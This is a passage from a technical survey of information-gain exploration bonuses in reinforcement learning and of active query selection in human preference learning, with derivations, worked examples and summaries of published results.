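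Over three random seeds, the smaller model did slightly better than VIME on most tasks. In a sparse-reward version of Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum, agents with either bonus solved the task. PPO, the standard learning algorithm to which the bonuses were added, could not solve it consistently alone. On a four-legged robot with a detailed reward, both bonuses did marginally worse than plain PPO. The method still rewards the agent in retrospect, as VIME does.

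### From information gain to disagreement

An ensemble makes it practical to use the second form of expected information gain:

EIG(s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − E[ H(s′ | θ, s, a) ]

With K networks, the estimated information gain is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. This difference is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and calculating it does not require observing the next state.

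Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, show how this simplifies further. Suppose that each network predicts a Gaussian with its own centre μ_k but the same fixed variance σ², which is what training on squared error amounts to. The entropy of such a Gaussian is ½ ln(2πeσ²) per dimension, wherever its centre lies. The second term is then the same for every state and action, so it cannot affect which action scores highest:

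EIG(s, a) = H( average of the K Gaussians ) − constant

The remaining entropy depends only on how the centres are spread out. It has no exact formula, so Sekar and her co-authors replace it with the variance of the centres, where μ̄ is their mean:

D(s, a) = Σ (μ_k − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

This is ensemble disagreement. The substitution is good when the predictions are close together and poor when they are far apart, as a calculation with two networks and one state variable shows. Distances are in standard deviations of the noise, the variance here divides by K, and the last column is ½ ln(1 + variance):

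| Distance between predictions | Exact gain (nats) | Variance | Logarithmic bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 16 | 1.42 |

At small distances the gain is about half the variance. At large distances it levels off at ln 2, because a single observation then reveals which of the two networks is right. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit as log K for K networks. The variance has no limit, and the logarithm grows much more slowly. The logarithm is an upper bound on the gain because no distribution with a given variance has more entropy than a Gaussian.

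With more than two networks, the variance can even rank two actions in the wrong order. Suppose four of five networks make the same prediction for one action, and the fifth is 20 units away. For another action, the five predictions are evenly spaced, 4 units apart. The variance is 64 for the first action and 32 for the second. But the exact gain is 0.50 nats for the first and about 1.5 for the second, because the second action's outcome would nearly always identify the best of the five networks.

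The derivation also requires the noise to be the same everywhere. Sekar et al. say that when the noise varies, disagreement still measures the information gained about the average outcome, but not what the agent could learn about the size of the noise.

### Disagreement as a reward

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, arrived at the same quantity from active learning. They adapted query by committee, in which the learner requests labels for the items on which several classifiers disagree. They wanted a bonus that would work on images and considered Bayesian networks like VIME's too hard to scale. Each agent trained five networks to predict features of the next image, and its only reward was the variance of their predictions.

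On standard Atari games, these agents matched or slightly beat agents rewarded for prediction error. Pathak and his co-authors also tried a Bayesian alternative that approximates posterior samples by randomly switching off units in a single network. The ensemble did better on a version of the games in which the previous action sometimes repeats at random.

The disagreement reward depends only on the agent's own networks, not on the next state. A program can therefore calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and adjust the policy to increase it without trial and error. VIME's agent has to try actions and reinforce the ones that scored well, because its reward depends on how the environment responds.

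The researchers used this on a robot arm that chose a position on a table, an angle, and whether to grasp or push, about 1.6 million possible actions. After 700 interactions, roughly 67% of its attempts touched an object from a set it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error with REINFORCE. That policy differed in both its reward and its training method. In a simulated version of the task, the researchers kept the disagreement reward and changed only the training method, and direct gradients learned about ten times faster than REINFORCE. Much of the robot's advantage over the REINFORCE policy may therefore have come from the gradients. Direct gradients worked only over short horizons, since the networks could not predict images far ahead.

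### Rewarding surprise and planning for it

Suppose an agent using VIME enters a room that its model did not predict. It receives a bonus for that step, and the next policy update makes it more likely to return. By then the model has trained on the room and the bonus has shrunk, so the agent goes back for information it already has and later has to unlearn the behavior. Shyam and his co-authors call this over-commitment, and they call this kind of exploration reactive.

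Pathak and his co-authors used a reward based on expected information gain, but a policy trained on it with PPO still learns only from states the agent has visited. An active explorer also predicts states it has not visited. If its networks all predict that a corridor leads to a door but make different predictions about what lies behind it, the agent can plan a route to the door before ever opening it.

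Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX) uses an ensemble of networks to build an imaginary reinforcement learning problem. The problem has the real states and actions and starts from the agent's current state. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network supplies the next state, and the reward, an estimate of information gain, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between all the networks' predictions. MAX finds a good policy for this problem, takes a real action with it, adds the result to the data, and retrains the networks. It then starts again with a new policy, so the policy isn't shaped by old rewards. To save time, it can retrain and replan at intervals instead of after every action.

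For continuous states, each network in MAX predicts a Gaussian with its own variance, so MAX has to compute both entropies. It replaces Shannon's entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, which, unlike Shannon's, has an exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians. For the two networks in the table above, this version gives 0.12, 0.38, 0.68 and 0.69 nats, all close to the exact gain. *UBP2* (2026), a method for learning from human preferences, applies the Rényi version to an ensemble of reward models but uses plain disagreement for the dynamics.

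Shyam and his co-authors first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which "left" and "right" are swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 runs, while two existing exploration methods had tried 40% of them after 60 runs. However, those methods were also designed to collect reward, while MAX only had to explore.

A test in a U-shaped maze is more informative because it included a control agent that used the same Rényi score without imagined experience. MAX steered a simulated four-legged robot to the far end in 40 runs, or 12,000 steps. By then, the control and an agent that sought prediction error had reached only about the midpoint. Planning therefore made a large difference even when the measure of information was the same. None of the methods produced a model of the maze that could support a task, which the researchers attribute partly to prediction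 errors that compound over long plans.

MAX also needs much more computation than reactive methods. It scores each imagined step as if the agent had learned nothing from the earlier steps, so on the chain it sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states. The bonus in *CIG* is meant to correct this.

### Exploring inside a world model

MAX worked with positions and velocities, and Sekar and her co-authors extended planned exploration to images with Plan2Explore. This agent learns a world model, a network that compresses each image into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change. Five small networks, trained alongside the world model, each predict the features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the reward. A method called Dreamer trains the policy entirely on sequences of internal states that the world model predicts, without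 generating images. Because the five networks are small, they add little computation.

Plan2Explore first explores without a task. The researchers then give it a reward function, which it uses to label its stored experience and train a new policy for that task inside the world model. They call its performance zero-shot if it collects no further experience. On 20 control tasks with only camera images as input, Plan2Explore generally did better than versions of MAX and a prediction-error method that were both adapted to the same world model. It came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward from the start, and did better on one task, a hopping robot.

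A test on the simulated cheetah makes the clearest case for exploring without a task. A Dreamer agent trained on running forward did about as badly as random exploration when asked to run backward or flip, because it had collected data only about running forward. Plan2Explore's data worked for all four tasks. The researchers also tested a version of Plan2Explore that could plan only one step beyond the states it had recorded, as a stand-in for retrospective exploration. It did worse than the full agent, which agrees with the MAX result, although each experiment used only three random seeds.

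### MaxInfoRL: balancing information against reward

Plan2Explore separates exploration from the task, so it doesn't have to weigh one against the other. An agent that does both at once needs a weight on the exploration bonus. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers usually fix that weight and tune it by hand. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024; published 2025) adjusts it automatically.

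They start from an approach called Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q is the future reward the agent expects from an action. The temperature α controls the randomness: at a high temperature all actions become about equally likely, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the best. This rule ignores how much the agent knows. If two actions have the same Q, it treats them alike even if the agent has tried one of them ten thousand times and the other never. MaxInfoRL adds the information gain I:

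π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/α + I(s, a) )

With equal values of Q, an action whose gain is one nat higher is now about 2.7 times as likely. Choosing actions this way is the same as maximising the average of Q − α log π + α I, where −log π rewards randomness in the policy. The two bonuses can differ greatly in size, so the practical version gives each its own temperature:

J(π) = E[ Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a) ]

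If α₂ is zero, this is soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. Q includes the bonuses from later steps as well as the task's rewards, so the agent can learn to cross familiar states to reach informative ones.

An ensemble predicts the next state and the reward, and the program calculates the gain from the logarithmic bound:

I(s, a) = Σ ln( 1 + σ_j²(s, a) / σ² )

The sum runs over the state variables and the reward, σ_j² is the variance of the ensemble's predictions for each, and σ² is the variance of the noise. For a Gaussian posterior the exact gain is half this sum, but the constant factor makes no difference once the program has normalised the bonus and adjusted its weight. The choice of σ matters more. Sukhija and colleagues fix it at 0.001, so a disagreement of 0.1 in one variable adds 9.2 to the sum and one of 0.01 adds 4.6. Plan2Explore's variance would differ by a factor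 of 100 between these cases.

SAC already has a way to tune α₁. It sets a minimum entropy for the policy and raises α₁ whenever the entropy falls below it. No comparable minimum for information gain would suit every task, because the amount available depends on the model and shrinks as the model improves. MaxInfoRL therefore keeps a second copy of the policy that follows the first with a delay, and requires the current policy to seek at least as much information as the copy:

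E[ I(s, a) ] under π ≥ E[ I(s, a) ] under the delayed copy

α₂ increases when the current policy falls short of the requirement and decreases when the policy exceeds it. This rule doesn't set a fixed amount of exploration. Because the copy follows the policy, the constraint mainly limits how quickly the agent can shift away from seeking information.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the best policy for the combined objective. They also analyze a simpler variant that follows a purely exploratory policy some of the time. They prove that its regret, the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial goes to zero. The regret proof covers only problems with a single state, and they leave extending it to full reinforcement learning for later work.

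In experiments with five seeds per task, the SAC version of MaxInfoRL did at least as well as every baseline on all the main control tasks, which ranged from a pendulum to a humanoid with 67 state variables. The baselines included SAC itself, a fixed sum of the two rewards, an earlier automatic weighting method, and agents that spent the first quarter of training on exploration alone. Each baseline matched it on some tasks and failed on others.

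The differences were largest when the researchers penalized the agent for large movements. Under that penalty, an agent that explores at random tends to learn to do nothing, and SAC struggled on two of the three tasks. The earlier weighting method quickly cut its bonus to zero and also got stuck. MaxInfoRL kept its bonus and did best, solving the pendulum task within 10,000 steps. On a simulated Unitree H1 robot, it beat SAC at walking and running but was slightly slower to learn to stand, which requires little exploration.

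The researchers also added the bonus to DrQv2, an algorithm that learns from images, and trained humanoids to stand, walk and run. To their knowledge, the resulting scores were the highest then published for an agent without a planning model. Even with no random noise in its actions, their agent beat ordinary DrQv2 on the walking task. In another test, they replaced information gain with a measure of novelty, the disagreement between networks that imitate a fixed random network. This version did worse than the original but still much better than SAC. So part of the benefit comes from a directed bonus with a well-adjusted weight, and part from the dynamics model.

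MaxInfoRL uses the ensemble only to compute the bonus, and how much this slows training depends heavily on the software. For 100,000 steps on the same graphics card, training time rose from 17 minutes to 39 in one implementation and from 5.6 minutes to 7.3 in another.

### Results since 2025

Several of the same researchers then returned to planning. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, train a policy inside the ensemble's average prediction, where it maximises

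Σ [ r(s, a) + λ ‖σ(s, a)‖ ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predictions, so this bonus is related to the β/√n count bonus. The method uses σ because an error in the predicted dynamics changes the predicted reward by at most an amount proportional to the error. With a large enough λ, the bonus covers this error, and with high probability the predicted reward plus the bonus overestimates what the policy will earn. If the agent then earns less than this total, it has visited states where its model was uncertain and collected data to correct the model. The researchers prove that regret over N runs is at most of the order of Γ^(3/2) √N, where Γ is the most information about the dynamics that N runs could provide. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows only as a power of log N, so the average regret per run goes to zero.

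This closes the theoretical gap left by MaxInfoRL, though the proof assumes Gaussian process models with reliable uncertainty estimates, which neural ensembles do not guarantee. In one experiment, a real radio-controlled car learned a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 trials, better than the previous best method.

Two other results from 2025 suggest the same. Caron and colleagues use their ensemble to generate imagined trajectories, add the expected information gain about both the next state and the reward, and train an ordinary policy on the result. They report that this method substantially outperformed the alternatives on sparse-reward and purely exploratory tasks. *EUBRL* (2025) proves nearly optimal worst-case regret for a Bayesian agent that uses its epistemic uncertainty to direct exploration.

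The broadest comparison is less flattering to information gain. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 kinds of intrinsic reward into agents built on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. They let the agents explore without a task and then measured how useful the resulting world models were. These are some of the mean gains across nine settings:

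| Intrinsic reward | What it favours | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | States far from earlier ones in a learned representation | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | States new both to this run and to the agent's lifetime | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | States where a network fails to imitate a fixed random one | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Variance of an ensemble's predictions | 19.8% |
| MAX | Divergence between an ensemble's predictions | 18.0% |
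| Prediction error | Transitions the model predicts badly | 17.7% |
| Conditional Information Gain | Disagreement not already explained by earlier steps | 10.7% |

The simplest of the three ensemble rewards did best, but it beat plain prediction error by only two points. Every agent in this study trained its exploration policy on imagined experience, so the comparison separates the effect of the reward from the benefit of planning. In the maze experiment, planning helped a great deal with the reward held fixed. Together, these results suggest that much of the progress since VIME came from planning, and less from better estimates of information gain. But the tasks did not include the deliberate sources of noise that prediction error handles worst.

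The ranking also changed with the environment. On 25 control tasks with joint positions as input, disagreement was among the best rewards, and many agents matched one trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, prediction error did very well before any practice on the task, and the best agent scored 51% as much as one trained for it. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. Keller and colleagues attribute this to Never Give Up's memory of what the agent has already seen in the current run, which matters in a game where each tool depends on earlier ones.

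## How is the most informative question to a person chosen?

The agents in the previous experiments could gather hundreds of thousands of steps of experience without taking up anyone's time. But a person comparing two robot motions has to watch both, and the answer gives at most one bit of information. Active preference learning methods therefore use much of their computation to choose each question.

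### Ask, update, repeat

Many of these methods, especially in robotics, assume a reward with a simple form:

R(ξ) = ω · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. A designer picks the list of features φ(ξ) in advance, and the unknown ω holds the weight that the person gives to each feature. For a simulated car, the features might be its speed, its heading, and its distances from the lane's centre and from other cars. The system keeps a posterior over ω and repeats four steps:

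1. It draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior.
2. It computes how likely each sampled vector makes each reply to each candidate query, and combines these probabilities into a score. The formula for the score is the acquisition function.
3. It asks the query with the highest score.
4. It updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, multiplying it at each ω by the probability of the reply and then rescaling.

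Suppose that the person would choose option A with probability 0.9 under half of the sampled vectors and 0.1 under the other half. The average probability is 0.5, so the reply has one bit of entropy. If the system knew ω, the reply would have 0.47 bits, whichever half ω was in. The query's expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the person picks A, the posterior probability of the first half rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

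If every sampled vector predicts 0.5, the reply is as hard to predict as the toss of a fair coin, but the query is worth zero bits (one bit minus one bit).

### BALD and Gaussian processes

BALD, the score from Houlsby and colleagues, performs this subtraction without assuming a weighted sum of features. The unknown is a function f that gives every item a value, and the prior over f is a Gaussian process. Under such a prior, the values of any set of items follow a joint bell curve, and a function k(u, v), called the kernel, gives the covariance between the values of u and v. A comparison depends only on the difference g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v), which is itself a Gaussian process with the kernel

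k_pref( (u, v), (u′, v′) ) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

This formula determines how much we learn about other pairs from one reply. If all the items are unrelated and have the same prior variance, the differences g(u, v) and g(u, w) have a correlation of one half because they share the item u. The correlation between g(u, v) and g(v, u) is −1, as expected, because they represent the same question with its options swapped.

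After some replies, the learner has a mean μ and a variance σ² for the difference within each pair. The score in bits is then

h( G( μ / √(σ² + 1) ) ) − C exp( −μ² / (2(σ² + C²)) ) / √(σ² + C²)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no reply, G is the cumulative normal curve, and C is √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The part before the minus sign is the entropy of the predicted reply. The rest is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the difference. That average has no exact formula, so Houlsby and colleagues substitute a bell curve for the entropy curve, at a cost of at most 0.27% in the average.

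A pair whose difference is known to be exactly zero scores 0 bits. If the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the pair scores 0.28 bits, and with a standard deviation of 3 it scores 0.67 bits. A pair with a mean difference of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 scores only 0.04 bits, because the learner can already guess the answer.

Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information a learner loses by using this formula instead of extensive sampling. On a cancer dataset, the bell-curve substitution lost about 0.2% of the information in the best query. Approximating the posterior lost far more, even for this fairly small model. Expectation propagation, a common method, lost about 7%, and the Laplace method, which takes less computation, lost about 40%.

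"Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing data, on three artificial datasets, eight standard classification datasets and three preference datasets derived from regression problems. BALD was the best method or close to it on all of them. Across the classification tasks, the next-best method needed a median of 1.4 more data points than BALD to reach 97.5% of the accuracy available from the whole pool. That method, which minimises expected future errors, also had access to the test inputs and took much longer to run.

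Maximum entropy sampling, which selects the point with the least predictable label, had the clearest failure in the comparison. It did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points because it doesn't account for noise in the labels. On many of the real datasets it did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. BALD sometimes did poorly on its first few choices, including on one of the preference datasets, so they suggest picking the first few questions at random.

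### Volume removal

In robotics, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a different score. It chooses the query that removes the most volume from the space of possible reward weights ω. If people never made mistakes, each reply would rule out every ω on one side of a plane, and the best question would cut the remaining space in half. In simulated driving, this method learned faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct new ones.

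Real people do make mistakes, so a reply only makes some weights less likely. Volume then means the total mass of the posterior before rescaling. A reply k multiplies the mass at each ω by P(k | Q, ω), the probability that a person with those weights gives that reply to query Q. The mass that disappears is

1 − p̄_k

where p̄_k is the average of P(k | Q, ω) over the posterior. The learner picks the query with the largest expected loss of mass. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) instead maximises the smaller of the two possible losses, so that a query does well whichever option the person prefers. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, proves that the two rules are equivalent for pairs.

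With two options and a mean predicted probability p̄ that the person picks the first, the expected loss is 2p̄(1 − p̄). Both this loss and the entropy of the reply are largest at p̄ = 0.5 and fall steadily on either side, so for pairs, volume removal puts questions in the same order as maximum entropy sampling. Neither method distinguishes a reply that is unpredictable because the person would choose at random from one that is unpredictable because the learner doesn't yet know the person's preference.

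If people answered without error, this would be harmless. Each ω would determine the reply, so no entropy would remain once ω was known, and the expected information gain would equal the entropy of the reply. Houlsby and colleagues point out a similar equivalence for classifiers with noise-free labels.

### The identical-options theorem

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing a person several copies of the same trajectory and asking which is best maximizes the volume removal objective, even though the answer gives no information about the person's preferences.

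The proof takes a few lines. The learner expects reply k with probability p̄_k, so for K options the expected volume removed is

Σ p̄_k (1 − p̄_k) = 1 − Σ p̄_k²

The probabilities of the K replies add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, with equality only when all the replies are equally likely. No query can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K. A query with identical options reaches this limit, because the person picks each option with probability 1/K whatever ω is. But the reply then shrinks the mass at every ω by the same factor, so rescaling restores the original distribution.

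The proof in the paper squares the probabilities for each ω and then averages them, while the version above averages first and then squares. The bound is the same either way. But under the paper's formula, a question that everyone would answer confidently removes no volume, which contradicts an example that follows the theorem. Averaging first also matches the researchers' sampling formula for volume removal.

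The theorem describes a tie for first place, but the problem is worse than a tie:

| Predictions that the person will choose A | Mean prediction | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 under every ω | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 under half, 0.1 under half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 under 60%, 0.1 under 40% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Volume removal prefers a useless question to one worth 0.51 bits, because the reply to the useful question is slightly easier to predict.

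Volume removal had nonetheless worked in earlier experiments. According to Bıyık, this is because the programs that search for the best query tend to stop at a good local optimum and rarely reach the useless global one.

The theorem also depends on the model of how people choose. To speed up sampling, the 2018 paper replaces the probability of a reply with min(1, exp(ω · ψ)), where ψ is the difference in features between the chosen option and the other. For identical options, this expression is 1 for both replies. If a learner also used it in the score, a question with identical options would remove no volume, and the failure would disappear. The failure remains with Bradley-Terry probabilities because they add up to one.

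### Why information gain asks easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain. With M sampled weight vectors, the score is

EIG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_k Σ_ω P(k | Q, ω) log₂ [ M P(k | Q, ω) / Σ_ω′ P(k | Q, ω′) ]

The fraction is the probability of a reply under one ω divided by its average over all the samples. For two samples that predict 0.9 and 0.1, each reply contributes 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.53. Adding the contributions of the two replies and dividing by the number of samples gives 0.53 bits, as before. Volume removal uses the same probabilities, so both scores take about the same amount of computation. Identical options now have the lowest possible score.

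The new score also favours questions that people find easy. Suppose that a person either likes or dislikes speed, with a weight of +1 or −1, and that two trajectories differ in speed by d. Either choice is equally likely given what the robot knows, so volume removal gives the same score for every d. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expected information gain is 0.002 bits for d = 0.1, 0.16 bits for d = 1, and the 0.72 bits found earlier for d = 3. The gain rises with d because a larger difference makes the person's reply more reliable.

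Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that is learning how fast to move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To split the range in half, volume removal would have the robot ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

A question is "easy" here if, according to the choice model, someone with known weights would answer it predictably. The score does not account for how long the clips are or how hard they are to follow. If the choice model is wrong about which comparisons people find hard, the score will be wrong too. Bıyık and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

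They also let people reply "about equal". This uses a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices. The chance of choosing option 1 becomes

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(2) − R(1)))

with the same expression for option 2 after swapping the rewards, and

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(1) P(2)

With δ = 1, a person who values both options equally says so 46% of the time, and a person who values one option 3 more than the other still calls them equal 10% of the time. With this extra reply, the three replies to a query with identical options are not equally likely, so such a query is no longer the best one under volume removal.

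Other researchers had noticed that volume removal often asks people to compare nearly identical trajectories. According to *APReL* (2021), a software library for comparing these methods, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer added a second objective to keep the trajectories different. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) replaces volume removal with information gain, citing volume removal's failure cases and information gain's better results.

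### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a person's replies. The program picked its queries from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, using 100 samples from the posterior. Success meant that the sampled weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the true ones.

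Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" reply. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes when answering its questions, especially early on, when a wrong answer can mislead the learner. Searching a fixed pool puts volume removal at a disadvantage, because the program checks every pair and cannot stop at a useful local optimum. But information gain still did better when the comparison was repeated on three of the tasks without the pool.

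In the user studies, 15 people worked with the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 with a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and they found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart, and the difference from information gain was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot.

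For the car and the tossing robot only, participants ended by seeing two trajectories, one optimised for each learned reward. They preferred the trajectory for the reward learned using information gain (p < 0.05 in both cases). These studies are small, and participants had first ranked the features by importance to encourage consistent answers, which probably made their preferences fit the linear model better.

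### How many questions to ask

Each question costs a person some time or effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the score and stop asking when

max over Q of [ EIG(Q) − c(Q) ] < 0

They give a proof that the best time to stop is when no single question is worth its cost. Replies can contain overlapping information, so a list of questions is worth at most the sum of what each would be worth if asked now. This means that if every question is worth less than its cost, any list of them is too.

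This argument holds for a list of questions fixed in advance. But the robot chooses each question after hearing the earlier replies, and a reply can make another question more valuable, so the rule can stop too early. Suppose a person cares about either how a robot drives or how it cooks, with equal probability, and has a favourite among four styles in that area. If asked about the other area, the person picks a style at random. Asking which area matters is worth 1 bit. Asking for a favourite among the four driving styles is also worth 1 bit at first, because half the time the answer is random. If every question costs 1.2 bits, the rule stops immediately, even though asking about the area and then about the styles in that area would gain 1 + 2 = 3 bits at a cost of 2.4.

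Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) published an expanded version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They acknowledge that information gain lacks the property needed to guarantee good results when questions are chosen adaptively, one at a time, but they still repeat the stopping theorem.

In simulations, the rule came close to the highest achievable total of information minus cost on all four tasks. But the researchers had set the cost by simulating 100 people and finding the value that would stop the questions once learning levelled off, then tested it on 100 other simulated people. Someone building a real system has no such runs to learn from and has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

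Starting with a better posterior also reduces the number of questions needed. The 2020 paper does this with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. With one demonstration and ten questions, the learner did as well as with 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three worked worse than one.

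The paper also argues that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. These experiments used volume removal. In a related user study with the physical arm, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. Choosing questions in batches is one way to shorten the wait.

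### Variance across an ensemble

The methods so far model the reward with a few weights or a Gaussian process. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) criticises volume-removal methods for being restricted to linear rewards and having no protection against false replies. The Bradley-Terry model does allow for mistakes, but it gives them a low probability unless the options are close in value.

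Neural networks remove the need for hand-picked features, but sampling from a posterior over their weights is difficult. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead used an ensemble of reward models when they trained deep reinforcement learning agents from human comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes their system as asking about the pair whose predicted preference has the highest variance across the ensemble.

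This variance is closely related to information gain. Let p be one network's probability that the person chooses A, and p̄ the ensemble's average. The information gain is h(p̄) minus the average of h(p). Near p̄, the entropy curve is approximately

h(p) ≈ h(p̄) + h′(p̄)(p − p̄) + ½ h″(p̄)(p − p̄)²

Averaging over the ensemble cancels the middle term, because the deviations from p̄ add up to zero. In nats, h″(p̄) is −1 / (p̄(1 − p̄)), so what remains is

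EIG ≈ Var(p) / ( 2 p̄(1 − p̄) )

A yes-or-no reply with probability p̄ has variance p̄(1 − p̄), so the gain is half the ratio of the networks' disagreement to the noise in the reply. Ensembles of dynamics models follow the same rule when their predictions are close together. Some examples with two networks show where it holds:

| Predictions | Variance | Approximate gain (nats) | Exact gain (nats) |
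|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.85 and 0.99 | 0.0049 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The approximation is very good for small disagreements and somewhat too low for large ones. The variance alone is less reliable because it leaves out the division by p̄(1 − p̄). It ranks the pair with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 above the pair with 0.85 and 0.99, although the second pair would provide about twice as much information. When the networks mostly agree on the answer, the raw variance underestimates how informative a surprising reply would be.

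The choice of question also depends on whether the program takes the variance of the networks' probabilities or of their votes. If one network predicts 0.49 and another 0.51, their votes split evenly and the variance of the votes is at its maximum, but the information gain is only 0.0002 nats. Houlsby and colleagues make the same objection to query by committee, which in its original form counts votes and ignores the confidence behind them.

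Zhou and Biyik tried information gain, disagreement and plain entropy with five methods for representing a neural network's uncertainty. Information gain gave the best results overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, samples neural reward models with little computation. It uses the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a Gaussian probability distribution over the hidden quantity and updates it after each measurement. Here, the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and each measurement is a person's reply.

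A Gaussian belief over all the weights would be too large. A network with 5,000 weights would need a covariance matrix with 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead assumes that useful networks lie in a much smaller space:

θ = A z + θ*

Here θ is the full list of weights, A and θ* are fixed, and z is a list of 200 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. To construct A, the program trains the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons, saves 200 of the intermediate weight settings, and finds the main directions in which they vary. The final setting becomes θ*. A random A also works and needs no labelled data, and in larger subspaces it does about as well as the trained A or better.

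For each question, the program draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full network, and computes the expected information gain from their predictions. When the reply arrives, it updates the mean μ and covariance Σ of z. The reply y is 1 for A and 0 for B, and ŷ is the predicted probability of A at the current mean. The filter approximates the curve of the Bradley-Terry model by a straight line with slope

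J = ŷ(1 − ŷ) × (gradient of A's reward − gradient of B's reward)

and then, in its simplest form, applies

K = Σ Jᵀ / ( J Σ Jᵀ + V )

μ ← μ + K(y − ŷ)

Σ ← Σ − K J Σ

where V is the assumed variance of the noise in a reply. The slope is largest when ŷ is near one half, so replies to close calls can move the belief the most. PreferenceEKF recomputes the line five times for each reply to improve the fit. After the update, it has no further need for that reply, whereas an ensemble normally has to train on all the earlier replies again.

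The choice of V strongly affects the filter's estimate. Suppose z is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, equal to the reward difference between A and B, and the person picks A. The exact posterior has mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. One filter update with V = 0.25, the true variance of a reply at even odds, gives mean 0.40 and variance 0.80. Zhou and Biyik fix V at 0.07, which gives mean 0.94 and variance 0.53. That value suits replies that are wrong about 7% or 8% of the time, but it gives replies too much weight when A and B have similar rewards. They report that the method is sensitive to all of its noise settings.

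### Results with neural reward models

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes running robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. They used 12 seeds per task. Each run began with eight labelled comparisons, followed by 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program supplied the replies, and about 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The score was the log-likelihood of unseen replies under the learned model, averaged over the course of learning.

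The comparison included four other ways of representing uncertainty, all choosing questions by information gain:

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Advantage of PreferenceEKF |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
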